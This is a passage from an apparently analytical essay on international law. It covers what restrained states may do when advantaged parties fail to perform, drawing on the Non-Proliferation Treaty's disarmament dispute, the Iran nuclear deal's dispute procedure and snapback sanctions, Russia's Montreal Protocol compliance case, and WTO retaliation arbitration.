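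Simma agreed with the result but thought the Court should have answered that question, and his own answer was no. He argued that Article 42 lets a state suspend a treaty only under the treaty itself or the Vienna Convention, which rules out an older right with looser conditions. He also worried about abuse, because a party that wrongly withholds performance within a country can be taken to court, but between states there is often no court to go to. He thought Greece's defenses were excuses its lawyers had devised afterwards. In 1970 he had been more sympathetic, and had wanted to keep a modest version of the right for breaches too small for Article 60.

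A state can reasonably argue, however, that withholding one performance does not suspend the treaty, which stays in operation while the state waits for its partner to perform. Xiouri (2019), in *The exceptio non adimpleti contractus in public international law*, treats withholding as a general principle of law that can fill gaps left by Article 60, although she finds the conditions for using it uncertain. Zelenovskaya, Matorina and Fomenko (2023), in *Exceptio Non Adimpleti Contractus and a Problem of Overinclusiveness in International Law*, also think the principle survives, but they see this as a problem because a government can choose whichever of the many overlapping grounds for not performing has the weakest conditions.

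James Crawford, who led the United Nations' work on state responsibility, changed his mind about where the principle belongs. State responsibility is the law on what follows when a state breaks an international duty, whether or not the duty comes from a treaty. In 1999 Crawford proposed an article that would have excused a state if another state's earlier breach had directly prevented it from complying. Like the Montreal Protocol's clause, the article would not have helped a government that could pay for its own factory conversions. Members of the United Nations commission had mixed reactions to the proposal. Some feared that one violation would lead to another, and the commission dropped it.

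By the time of his *Third report on State responsibility* (2000), Crawford saw withholding as a matter for the law of treaties. According to Zelenovskaya and colleagues, he and Simon Olleson argued in an article that year that treaty law should take priority because it has the more specific rules on unperformed treaty duties. Crawford later agreed with Simma that nothing remains of the principle outside Article 60. The commission's final view in 2001 differed slightly, describing withholding as a feature of certain mutual obligations rather than a general excuse.

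On that view, the result depends on whether the parties meant one duty to be owed in return for the other. This is easy to tell in the exchange of prisoners but harder in a large treaty, where a promise of money may appear many articles away from the duty it was given in return for, with nothing in the text to connect them. A restrained party would be unwise to rely on the principle unless the treaty makes the connection plain, in which case the treaty already contains something close to a conditional clause.

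### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is a temporary refusal to perform a duty, meant to make another state stop breaking the law. It would normally be illegal, but the other state's violation excuses it. The violation does not have to be a material breach, so countermeasures are available in some cases that Article 60 does not cover. The aim of pressuring the other state distinguishes a countermeasure from withholding performance, which a state does to avoid giving something when it has not received what it was promised in return.

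The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set the conditions for countermeasures. India would have to ask the United States to pay, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, although it could take urgent steps to protect its rights. It would have to choose measures that it could reverse as far as possible, and stop once the United States complied. It could not use force or violate fundamental human rights. If a court later decided that contributions were voluntary, India's refusal to perform would have been illegal from the start.

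A countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury, given the seriousness of the violation and the rights at stake. According to a United Nations record of the meeting, Crawford told the commission in 2000 that no government had questioned this principle, though some were concerned about how much would depend on it. If the missing American money would have paid for ten factory conversions, leaving ten factories unconverted might be proportionate, but restarting CFC production across the country would not be.

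Two disputes show how tribunals apply the proportionality test. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris. The United States threatened to end Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The two airlines' losses would not have been equal, but arbitrators found the American response not clearly disproportionate because the dispute also involved a principle that mattered for other routes. In the Danube case, Hungary had wrongly abandoned its part of the joint works, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river for its own use. The International Court of Justice held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a river that belonged to both countries.

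### Duties owed to everyone

The airline dispute was easy to contain because the United States owed those landing rights only to France. Some treaties with many members work the same way. Suppose 50 countries have an extradition treaty and Spain refuses to hand over suspects to Turkey. Turkey can refuse Spain's requests in return, and the other 48 countries lose nothing.

Duties to protect the ozone layer cannot be divided up like this, because each member owes its cuts to all the others, and any of them can object if it stops. The International Court of Justice took the same view of duties under the climate treaties in its 2025 opinion on climate change. If India stopped its cuts to put pressure on the United States, it would also harm Australia, which has one of the world's highest rates of skin cancer. As a countermeasure, this would be excused only against the United States, so India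 would still be violating the rights of Australia, which might have paid its contribution in full and on time.

India could look for a duty that it owed to the United States alone. In the 1980s Willem Riphagen, one of Crawford's predecessors, proposed a special category of countermeasures for duties directly connected with the one the other side had broken, but the commission rejected it in 1992. A countermeasure does not have to involve the same treaty, so India could, for example, restrict American airlines' landing rights under a separate agreement. That might persuade the United States to pay without harming the ozone layer, but India would still have to convert its factories without the money to do so.

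This is hard on India, which has not broken the treaty either but must bear the consequences of the American default so that Australia does not. India could claim compensation from the United States, but it would need a court whose authority the United States had accepted. The rule is easier to defend when the party it restrains can afford to perform and wait for its money, but it may require the impossible of a country that cannot.

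### Changed circumstances

Duval's other argument would avoid the problem of dividing the duty between members, because a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from the whole treaty. Under Article 62, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the duties they still have to perform. Duval thinks a failure of funding would meet both conditions, because developing countries joined on the promise of help and would lack the means to make the cuts without it.

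Her argument from change of circumstances is weaker than her argument from material breach. Article 62 excludes changes that the parties foresaw, a condition she does not discuss. Negotiators in London foresaw that the money might fall short, since they spent much of the meeting arguing about it. Article 62 also concerns circumstances that existed when the parties made the treaty, and in 1990 the money was only a promise of future payment. If every broken promise counted as a change of circumstances, states could use Article 62 to avoid the limits that Article 60 places on responses to a breach.

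Missing money would probably not transform India's duties either. India would still have to eliminate the same chemicals by the same dates, though at much greater cost. In the Danube case, Hungary argued that the end of communism, the project's falling profitability and new environmental knowledge had together changed the circumstances fundamentally. The International Court of Justice disagreed and held that the rule should apply only in exceptional cases. India would have a better argument if every donor stopped paying, but a default by one of them would be a smaller change than those Hungary had described.

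Duval doubted the argument would be useful even if it succeeded, because a country that withdrew would face the protocol's trade restrictions. But Article 62 also allows suspension, so India could ask to stop its cuts and remain a party. It would have to give the same notice as under Article 60, and the United States could raise the same objections.

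## Whether failure to disarm releases non-nuclear states

The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has no clause on what happens if a party breaks its promises. The NPT recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. In return for the other members' promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, these five promised to help them use nuclear energy peacefully and to negotiate on disarmament. The five still have nearly 12,000 warheads between them, and some lawyers and diplomats argue that this releases the other members from their promise.

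### The exchange

Article II forbids a non-nuclear state to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. *Going, Going, Gone?* (Evans 2021) finds widespread support for the view that "manufacture" means physically building a weapon or, at most, its key parts. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union proposed also banning preparations, but the United States rejected this. A country can therefore enrich uranium and train nuclear engineers without violating Article II. Article III requires it to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

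Article IV affirms every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "in conformity with" Articles I and II. Ford (2011), in *Misinterpreting the NPT*, reads "in conformity with" as a condition, so that a state seeking a bomb loses the protection of Article IV. Ford, an American lawyer who spoke for the United States at the 2005 review conference, was answering a book by the law professor Daniel Joyner, who rejects that reading. If Ford is right, the NPT contains a conditional clause, but it favors the providers. Article II does not similarly make restraint conditional on what the nuclear states do.

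Members also undertake to facilitate exchanges of nuclear equipment and know-how. Ford considers such sharing discretionary, because negotiators rejected proposals for a firm right to supplies. Joyner argues that suppliers may not lawfully attach conditions to sharing. The treaty's wording resembles the donors' promise to "facilitate" assistance under the Trade Facilitation Agreement, and is similarly hard to enforce.

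Article VI applies to nuclear and non-nuclear states alike. Each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament, which would cover other weapons too.

### The argument for release

A non-nuclear state that wanted to build weapons because the five had not disarmed would have to establish five points:

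1. Article VI is legally binding.
2. The nuclear states have breached it.
3. The breach is material.
4. The law of treaties lets other members suspend the NPT in response.
5. The suspension covers the duty not to acquire nuclear weapons.

Joyner (2012), in *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, argues that the nuclear states, led by the United States, distorted a balanced treaty by putting non-proliferation ahead of disarmament and peaceful use. According to Ford, Joyner calls this a material breach that would let non-nuclear states suspend the treaty between themselves and the nuclear states. Ford takes him to imply that they could then acquire weapons. Ford also says that diplomats from Iran and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, have made similar claims but argued them less well.

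### What Article VI requires

The International Court of Justice (1996) interpreted Article VI in an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. It held unanimously that states must pursue in good faith, and "bring to a conclusion", negotiations on nuclear disarmament. On this interpretation, decades of sincere talks without a result would not be enough.

Ford's *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007) objects that the Court's remarks on Article VI carry less authority than its answer to the question before it, because nobody had asked it about Article VI. The paper adds that the text requires states to "pursue" negotiations and does not mention concluding them, although the drafters used firm language for the duties of non-nuclear states. No government can conclude a negotiation alone, so it would be odd to find China in breach if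 it negotiated honestly and Russia walked out.

The drafting history also supports Ford's position. Mexico proposed the good-faith wording together with a list of specific disarmament goals, but the American and Soviet negotiators kept only the wording. Even Jorge Castañeda, the Mexican ambassador who introduced it, called it an "imperfect obligation", according to Chatham House's *Disarmament as Politics*.

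Ford has the better argument. Roscini (2015), in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI*, is much more critical of the nuclear states than Ford is, but also concludes that they need not reach an agreement. Ford notes that Joyner also thinks the Court was wrong. The nuclear states do have a duty to negotiate, which Roscini defines using older cases, including a 1957 arbitration between France and Spain over a lake in the Pyrenees. A state violates such a duty if it breaks off talks without justification, delays abnormally, or systematically refuses to consider the other side's proposals. Article VI is therefore binding, but a complaint has to be about how a government has negotiated rather than how many warheads it has.

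### Whether the nuclear states have broken it

Their critics gained new evidence in February 2026, when New START expired. The treaty had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations. For the first time in decades, no binding agreement limits the two largest arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* concludes that none of the five can credibly claim to be meeting Article VI. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative (2026), a group of non-nuclear states that includes Japan and Germany, described progress as stalled amid a new arms race. Both countries rely on American nuclear protection, so they have little reason to exaggerate.

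The usual American defense is that arsenals have shrunk enormously. According to Ford's 2007 article, the United States had about 24,300 warheads in 1980 and the Soviet Union had 36,300, several times what the United States or Russia has today. These cuts are good evidence that the two governments negotiated seriously in the late 1980s and 1990s, but much weaker evidence that they are doing so in 2026. Ford's own test is whether a state is pursuing negotiations in good faith, and a government can stop doing so after making large cuts.

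Ford also points out that Article VI binds every party, so if inaction is a breach, most non-nuclear states are in breach too. They have hardly pursued a treaty on general disarmament. But they have no warheads to negotiate about, and Evans reasonably suggests that the nuclear states have a special responsibility because the article mostly concerns their stockpiles.

Determining which of the five is at fault is harder. In 2026 the United States proposed arms-control talks among all of them, and China replied that it had "no interest", accusing the country with the largest arsenal of shifting its responsibilities onto others. Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year, but the United States had not accepted (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Each government can blame another, much as rich countries could when they jointly missed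 their climate finance goal. Because the law presumes good faith until someone proves otherwise, a complaint that one state refused a particular proposal without good reason would be stronger than a general complaint that the five have not disarmed.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, sought a ruling that the nuclear-armed states had failed in their duty to negotiate disarmament. In April 2014 it filed applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine of them. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and of those three only Britain belongs to the NPT. The claims against India and Pakistan therefore depended on the duty to negotiate having become customary law, and Roscini doubts that it has.

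In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases without deciding whether anyone had violated a duty to negotiate. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because the three governments could not have known it was making a claim against them in particular. Two months before filing, the Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that states with nuclear arsenals were failing in their duties. The Court thought this statement too general, and Britain had not attended the conference. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

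Another state could have avoided this problem by sending Britain a detailed complaint before going to court. But in 2017 Britain changed its terms for accepting the Court's jurisdiction, excluding disputes about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also agreed to take part.

### Whether the breach is material

Joyner first draws on the treaty's negotiations to argue that Article VI is essential to it and that a breach of the article is therefore material. According to a review from the Arms Control Association, the nuclear states' early drafts covered only stopping the spread of weapons, and the articles on peaceful use and disarmament were added after non-nuclear states joined the talks. Joyner stresses that the treaty would not have existed without those articles.

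Ford replies that a provision can be necessary to reach agreement and still mean very little, because negotiators sometimes accept deliberately empty language so that the losing side can say it gained something. He also says that American diplomats came up with the familiar description of the NPT as having three equal "pillars" only in the 1980s, to draw attention away from disarmament.

Ford's reply may well explain why Article VI is vague, but a vague provision can still be essential. In the preamble, the parties declare their intention to end the arms race and move toward nuclear disarmament, which is good evidence that these were among the treaty's purposes. Joyner therefore has the stronger case on this point. His more difficult problem is what another state could lawfully do about the breach.

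### Whether a state could suspend its promise not to acquire weapons

Suppose Egypt, which has no nuclear weapons, decided that the United States had materially breached Article VI and wanted to build a bomb in response. It would have to justify this under customary law, because the Vienna Convention's rules do not apply directly to a treaty from 1968.

Egypt would have trouble arguing that it could withhold its own performance, because negotiators considered tying non-proliferation to actual disarmament and decided against it. In the 1960s India and Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, wanted a treaty with that link. The United States and the Soviet Union refused, arguing that a package deal would put both aims at risk, and Ford notes that even the other non-aligned states in the talks did not back the demand. The Americans instead suggested regular reviews where members could complain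 about slow progress.

Suspension for material breach does not require such a link, but Egypt might have lost the right by waiting. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state that knows about a breach cannot use it to suspend a treaty after agreeing that the treaty continues in operation. NPT members agreed to continue the treaty in 1995, when they extended it indefinitely. Egypt could still complain about what the nuclear states have done since then.

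Even so, Article 60 would help Egypt little more than it would help India in the ozone example. The other members would never agree unanimously to let Egypt build a bomb. If Egypt suspended the treaty toward the United States alone, it would still be bound by its promise to members such as Jordan and Greece, and building a bomb would break that promise.

Egypt's strongest argument for release would rely on the rule about breaches that radically change every party's position, because the rule's drafters had disarmament treaties in mind. But in 1980, the year before Egypt joined the NPT, the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 60,000 warheads. The failure to negotiate away the much smaller number that remain has not made Egypt's restraint more dangerous than it was when Egypt joined. The argument would be much stronger if a nuclear state gave weapons to one of Egypt's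 rivals, which would violate Article I.

The argument for release therefore probably fails, even if the United States has committed a material breach. Many non-nuclear states would gain little if it succeeded, because they have also promised in other treaties not to acquire nuclear weapons. Brazil and Mexico, for example, belong to a treaty that bans nuclear weapons throughout Latin America.

### Leaving under Article X

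A state can leave the NPT without showing that anyone has breached it. Under Article X, it must decide that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests, and it makes that initial judgment itself. It must then give the other members and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice and explain the events. Evans calls these requirements relatively weak.

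Fifty years of slow disarmament would be hard to call an extraordinary event. A return to nuclear testing, or a rapid buildup by a neighboring nuclear power, would fit that description better. If Egypt withdrew on such grounds, it would be released from its promise to Jordan and Greece, as well as to the United States, not to acquire nuclear weapons. It would also give up its claim to help under Article IV, and suppliers would probably cut it off.

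Only North Korea has used Article X. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, changed its mind before the notice took effect, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. As Finke notes, it cited American hostility and an IAEA resolution, and many other members still do not accept that it has left. Its example suggests that a government willing to accept isolation and sanctions can obtain a bomb this way, whatever other states think of its legal reasons.

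### What non-nuclear states have done instead

Article X gave non-nuclear states one strong opportunity to bargain. It set an initial term of 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 Indonesia and several other states favored renewable 25-year terms, which would have worked much like a conditional obligation because members could have decided at each renewal whether the nuclear states had done enough.

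Instead, members extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted decisions on stronger reviews and disarmament goals, along with a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The goals included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Governments signed such a ban that year, but it has not entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist. The non-nuclear states had agreed to permanent restraint in exchange for further promises, and they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire. Many had good reason to accept, because the treaty also kept their neighbors from acquiring nuclear weapons.

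At the 2000 review conference, all members agreed on 13 practical steps toward disarmament, but the United States withdrew its support for them within three years. Joyner treats the steps as a binding agreement about what Article VI means. Ford finds no sign that the delegates intended this and warns that governments would stop agreeing to such documents if lawyers later made them binding. Roscini thinks that if the steps are the standard for compliance, the nuclear states have done little or nothing to meet it.

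In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a new treaty banning nuclear weapons. No state with nuclear weapons has signed it. In 2023 its 69 members declared that the five nuclear-weapon states were failing to meet their NPT obligations, according to Jaramillo (2023), whose organization campaigns for disarmament. Yet by joining the new treaty, those 69 had promised a second time, on stricter terms, not to acquire nuclear weapons. Withdrawal takes 12 months instead of the NPT's three, and a member cannot complete it during an armed conflict. They responded to the broken bargain by restraining themselves further and trying to shame the nuclear states.

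Some governments have been less willing to accept broader inspections. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had a secret weapons program, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors access to more sites and information. Well over a hundred states have accepted it, but Brazil and Egypt have not. Brazil's 2008 defense strategy ruled out accepting any further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear states made progress on disarmament.

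Brazil's refusal is lawful because the protocol is voluntary, and Brazil could reverse it at any time. Brazil also does not need a court to find that any state has breached Article VI. But weaker inspections make it harder for Argentina to be sure what Brazil is doing, although the two countries have reduced this problem by inspecting each other's facilities since the early 1990s. There is also little sign that the refusal has moved any nuclear state toward disarmament.

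### The 2026 review conference

Members met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft outcome document. The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the passages they weakened or removed included a call for a successor to New START and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

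Even this weaker text failed, though mainly because of a dispute over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected that sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president decided there was no consensus and did not put the document forward. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

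Iran's representative called the refusal of the United States, Britain and France to eliminate their arsenals a "manifest violation" of their obligations. Brazil, Egypt and four other non-nuclear states complained more mildly that the nuclear states had shown too little flexibility. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' senior disarmament official, told the nuclear states they were wrong to assume that other states would keep their promises if the nuclear states did not disarm.

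So far, though, that assumption has mostly held. Scheinman (2021), in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, finds little evidence that steps toward disarmament lead to particular non-proliferation results. Most non-nuclear states have their own reasons not to build a bomb, including the cost and the risk that their neighbors would build one too. The nuclear states therefore have little reason to fear that these states will leave the treaty.

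The failed document would have introduced structured discussions of the nuclear states' reports on their actions. Many other members had wanted these discussions to hold the nuclear states to account. The next review conference is in 2031.

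## Who decides that an advantaged party has failed

No court or committee has ever ruled on whether the nuclear-weapon states have broken their promise to negotiate on disarmament, so every government can keep its own opinion. A clause that releases a restrained party after a finding of failure would end in the same stalemate unless it also specified who makes the finding. Negotiators have four main choices:

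| Who decides | Who can block a finding | Usual time | Evidence the decider can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aggrieved state | Nobody | Days, if it wishes | None from the other side |
| A political meeting | A member with a veto, or enough members to defeat a vote | Weeks to more than a year | Reports and explanations, though members can vote without them |
| An expert committee | Usually the political meeting it reports to | Weeks to months | Mostly what governments agree to hand over |
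| A court or arbitrator | A state that has not accepted its authority | Years | Documents and answers, and it can hold a refusal against a state |

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers shows how several of these work. It is also a rare case in which nobody disputed what the provider had done, because the American president announced it on television.

### What the Iran deal allowed

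Iran made the deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. It limited Iran's enrichment of uranium, which makes it usable as reactor fuel and, if taken much further, in bombs. For 15 years Iran would enrich to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% considered weapons-grade, and would keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched uranium. For ten years it would have no more than 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching, at its main plant. In return, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations would lift economic sanctions. Iran had to perform first, and the sanctions ended in January 2016, after IAEA inspectors had confirmed that it had made the initial cuts.

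The deal describes these measures as voluntary, so it was a political agreement and not a treaty. But the UN Security Council endorsed it and attached the full text to a binding resolution, *Resolution 2231 (2015)*. Two of its paragraphs cover what a participant may do when another fails to perform.

In paragraph 26, the United States promised not to bring back the sanctions it had lifted and not to impose new nuclear-related ones. The paragraph adds that Iran "has stated" it would treat either as grounds to stop performing "in whole or in part". Iran would not need anyone to agree that sanctions were back, and it could choose how much of its own performance to withhold. However, the wording only records what Iran said it would do, and the other governments did not clearly accept that Iran had a right to do it.

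Paragraph 36 gives every participant a firmer right to stop performing, but only after a procedure. A complaint goes first to a Joint Commission of all the participants, which has 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers then get another 15 days. During that time either side can ask for an opinion from an Advisory Board, which has one member chosen by each side and a third who is independent. The commission then has five days to consider the opinion, which is not binding. If the complaining state is still dissatisfied after these 35 days and "deems" the problem to be significant non-performance, it can stop performing in whole or in part. That state therefore makes the final judgment, although the procedure can delay it and an unfavorable opinion might embarrass it.

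The complaining state could also notify the Security Council, and the UN sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Iran could in theory have used this remedy, but it would have been foolish to. If Iran had complained that the United States was withholding sanctions relief, the United States could have vetoed the resolution, and Iran would have lost the UN's relief as well.

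### The American exit and Iran's response

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on May 8, 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. By November the United States had restored its sanctions, including penalties for foreign companies that bought Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to less than half a million in just over a year. European governments opposed the withdrawal and did not reimpose their own sanctions, but most large European companies stopped trading with Iran rather than risk losing the American market.

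Iran complained to the Joint Commission within days. The remaining participants met several times without finding a way to restore Iran's trade. Iran still kept to the limits for a year, then announced in May 2019 that it would abandon them in stages and return to them if it received the economic benefits of the deal.

| Date | Limit in the deal | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 300 kg of enriched uranium | Exceeded the limit |
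| July 2019 | Enrichment to 3.67% | Enriched to about 4.5% |
| November 2019 | No enrichment at the underground Fordow plant | Resumed enrichment there |
| January 2020 | 5,060 centrifuges at the main plant | Announced that it would no longer limit their number |
| January 2021 | Enrichment to 3.67% | Enriched to 20% |
| April 2021 | Enrichment to 3.67% | Enriched to 60% |

On January 14, 2020, Britain, France and Germany opened a formal dispute, arguing that Iran had no legal grounds to stop performing because it had never properly started the paragraph 36 procedure. Iran replied that its 2018 letters to the Joint Commission had started the procedure. It also relied on paragraph 26, which does not mention a procedure.

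Iran has the better argument about its first steps. The United States had restored the sanctions that paragraph 26 covers, and Iran had waited far longer than 35 days. The later steps are harder to defend. Uranium enriched to 60% has almost no civilian use, and Iran's engineers would keep the knowledge they gained by making it. But the deal did not require a response to be proportionate to the failure that prompted it.

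Because Iran judged the matter itself, it could act without permission and on its own timetable, but its judgment bound nobody else. The three European governments had not reimposed sanctions, and they treated Iran's response to the United States as a breach of Iran's promises to them.

### The return of UN sanctions

The United States was the first to try to bring back the UN sanctions. In August 2020 it notified the Security Council that Iran was not meeting its commitments, pointing out that Resolution 2231 still named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members objected that the United States had left the deal, and the Council's president took no action. The United States declared the sanctions restored anyway, and almost every other government ignored the declaration.

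Britain, France and Germany sent their own notification on August 28, 2025. A Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so a veto normally protects a state from sanctions. The deal's negotiators had reversed this by requiring a vote to keep the sanctions lifted. Any one permanent member could therefore ensure that sanctions returned, as the Carnegie Endowment (2015) pointed out. No permanent member needed its veto, because only four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted on September 19, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A second draft, which would have extended the relief, failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on September 27.

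The deal allowed 65 days from first complaint to renewed sanctions. The dispute that the Europeans opened in 2020 went on for more than five and a half years before sanctions returned, mostly because they kept hoping for a negotiated solution.

The British ambassador told the Council that a participant only had to notify it of what the participant believed was significant non-performance. The three governments had plenty of evidence. Britain later said that more than 60 IAEA reports had described Iran's nuclear escalation, according to a United Nations transcript. But before the sanctions returned, nobody had to assess this evidence or rule on China's objection that American sanctions had deprived Iran of the deal's benefits and left it no choice but to scale back its compliance. That objection would probably have been Iran's main defense in a court.

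Russia and China consider the notification invalid and maintain that all UN sanctions ended permanently on October 18, 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Most other Council members think the sanctions are in force. The committee that supervises them works by consensus, so Russia and China can stop it from acting. In April 2026 they rejected the candidates for its panel of experts, and on September 17 they vetoed a resolution, supported by 11 members, to renew the panel's mandate (Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026)). By August the dispute had also kept the Council from agreeing on that year's committee chairs, the longest such delay in its history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight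 month deadlock* (2026).

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. A second war began in February 2026. In June, the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal to end it, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026), but diplomacy had stalled by the fall. In September, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for violating its inspection duties. The Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China oppose action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says it will accept inspections only as part of a broader agreement.

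Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that in November inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites and could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. Before the 2025 attacks, that stock included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. No international body has formally found that the United States failed to keep its side of the bargain.

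### The ozone parties and Russia

The parties to the Montreal Protocol had an easier question to decide in 1995, because Russia admitted that it would have trouble complying. Russia counted as an industrialized country, so it had neither the developing countries' ten-year delay nor access to the Multilateral Fund. In October 1994 it warned the other parties that it would probably miss the January 1, 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs and several other chemicals, and that it wanted up to five more years.

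According to Werksman's *Compliance and Transition* (1996), Russia argued that the Soviet Union, rather than Russia, had joined the protocol, and that the Soviet collapse was beyond anyone's control and had fundamentally changed the circumstances. Russia also complained that it was now poorer than many of the countries it was supposed to help. The protocol's compliance committee treated a May 1995 statement by Russia as a formal admission of difficulty. Russia and the committee could not agree on monitoring and trade, so the committee sent its recommendations to the annual meeting in December without Russia's full consent.

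The meeting recommended international funding for Russia and restricted its exports of the chemicals. It acknowledged that the phase-out would be gradual and continue after the deadline, but it did not grant an extension. Russia objected and demanded a vote. The protocol's secretariat replied that, by the parties' usual practice, a decision passed by consensus if only one party objected, and that the meeting's report would record the objection. Werksman calls this "consensus minus one". The parties had overridden a lone objector only once before, when Japan had reservations about the Fund's legal status.

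The parties reached this decision 14 months after Russia's first warning. Even then they did not formally find Russia in violation, because the deadline was still a few weeks away. They were more successful at getting evidence, largely because Russia needed money. The Global Environment Facility approved Russia's grants in stages and made the second stage depend on Russia's answers to the committee's questions. A committee has no such leverage over a rich state that has failed to pay, because that state receives no grant that could be withheld.

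Russia was also failing as a provider of funds. It owed the Multilateral Fund more than $54 million and wanted a temporary release from its duty to contribute, too. The meeting acted against Russia because it was about to release too many ozone-depleting chemicals, but the parties took no formal decision on its arrears.

"Consensus minus one" would help developing countries against a defaulting donor that no other state supported. If a second donor also objected, there would be no consensus, and the rich countries could defeat a finding in a vote under the protocol's double-majority rule.

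### Experts who can only advise

The ten members of the committee that handled Russia's case represent governments, although it is sometimes described as an expert body. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, found that it could only discuss violations, publicize them and make recommendations to the full meeting. The committee invited explanations in 16 cases where countries had persistently failed to report their data. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought some data or sent it shortly beforehand. A threat to cut off Mauritania's funding produced almost immediate results. Victor saw direct influence only where states could comply fairly easily.

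Independent experts might be harder to accuse of bias, but governments rarely give them the power to decide. The Iran deal's Advisory Board could give only a non-binding opinion, and the expert group under the Trade Facilitation Agreement only makes a recommendation. Experts are probably most useful for establishing facts that a political body would otherwise argue about. In July 2019, for example, IAEA inspectors confirmed within days that Iran had passed the deal's 300-kilogram stockpile limit and 3.67% enrichment limit. They could do this because Iran had agreed to cameras, seals and electronic measurement of its enrichment.

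Inspectors checked Iran's compliance, but nobody independent measured how much trade and banking Iran had gained from the lifting of sanctions. If Iran thought that a remaining sanction was undermining the relief, it had to consult the government responsible and then complain to the Joint Commission. The lack of independent measurement mattered little after 2018, because the American failure was obvious. It would matter much more if a provider delivered only part of what it had promised. An AI treaty that put inspectors in Brazil's data centers would also need someone to measure the computing power that Brazil received.

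### Courts and arbitrators

In July 2018 Iran also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. It sued under a 1955 friendship treaty because the nuclear deal gave the Court no role. In October the judges ordered the United States to remove obstacles to trade in medicine, food and aircraft safety parts, and the American government announced the same day that it was ending the 1955 treaty. The Court took until February 2021 to decide that it could hear the main case, and by then Iran was enriching uranium to 20%.

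WTO members have given adjudicators more power. A panel, usually of three people, decides whether a member has broken the rules. Governments have to answer its questions, and it can draw unfavorable conclusions if they refuse. If the losing member doesn't comply within a set period, often about a year, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. When the loser objects to the amount, arbitrators set it, and the members of the original panel normally fill this role. They aim to match the harm:

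permitted retaliation per year = exports if the loser had complied − actual exports

In 1999 the United States asked to impose $202 million a year in trade retaliation for the European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The arbitrators estimated how much more American beef Europeans would have bought without the ban, and allowed $116.8 million. They did not reconsider whether the ban was legal. The Europeans had objected to the American figure, so they had to show that it was too high.

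The amount of retaliation that arbitrators allow depends heavily on what they assume compliance would have looked like. Antigua and Barbuda complained in 2003 that the United States was shutting out its online gambling companies. It won and asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. In December 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million a year, mainly because they assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only its market for bets on horse races.

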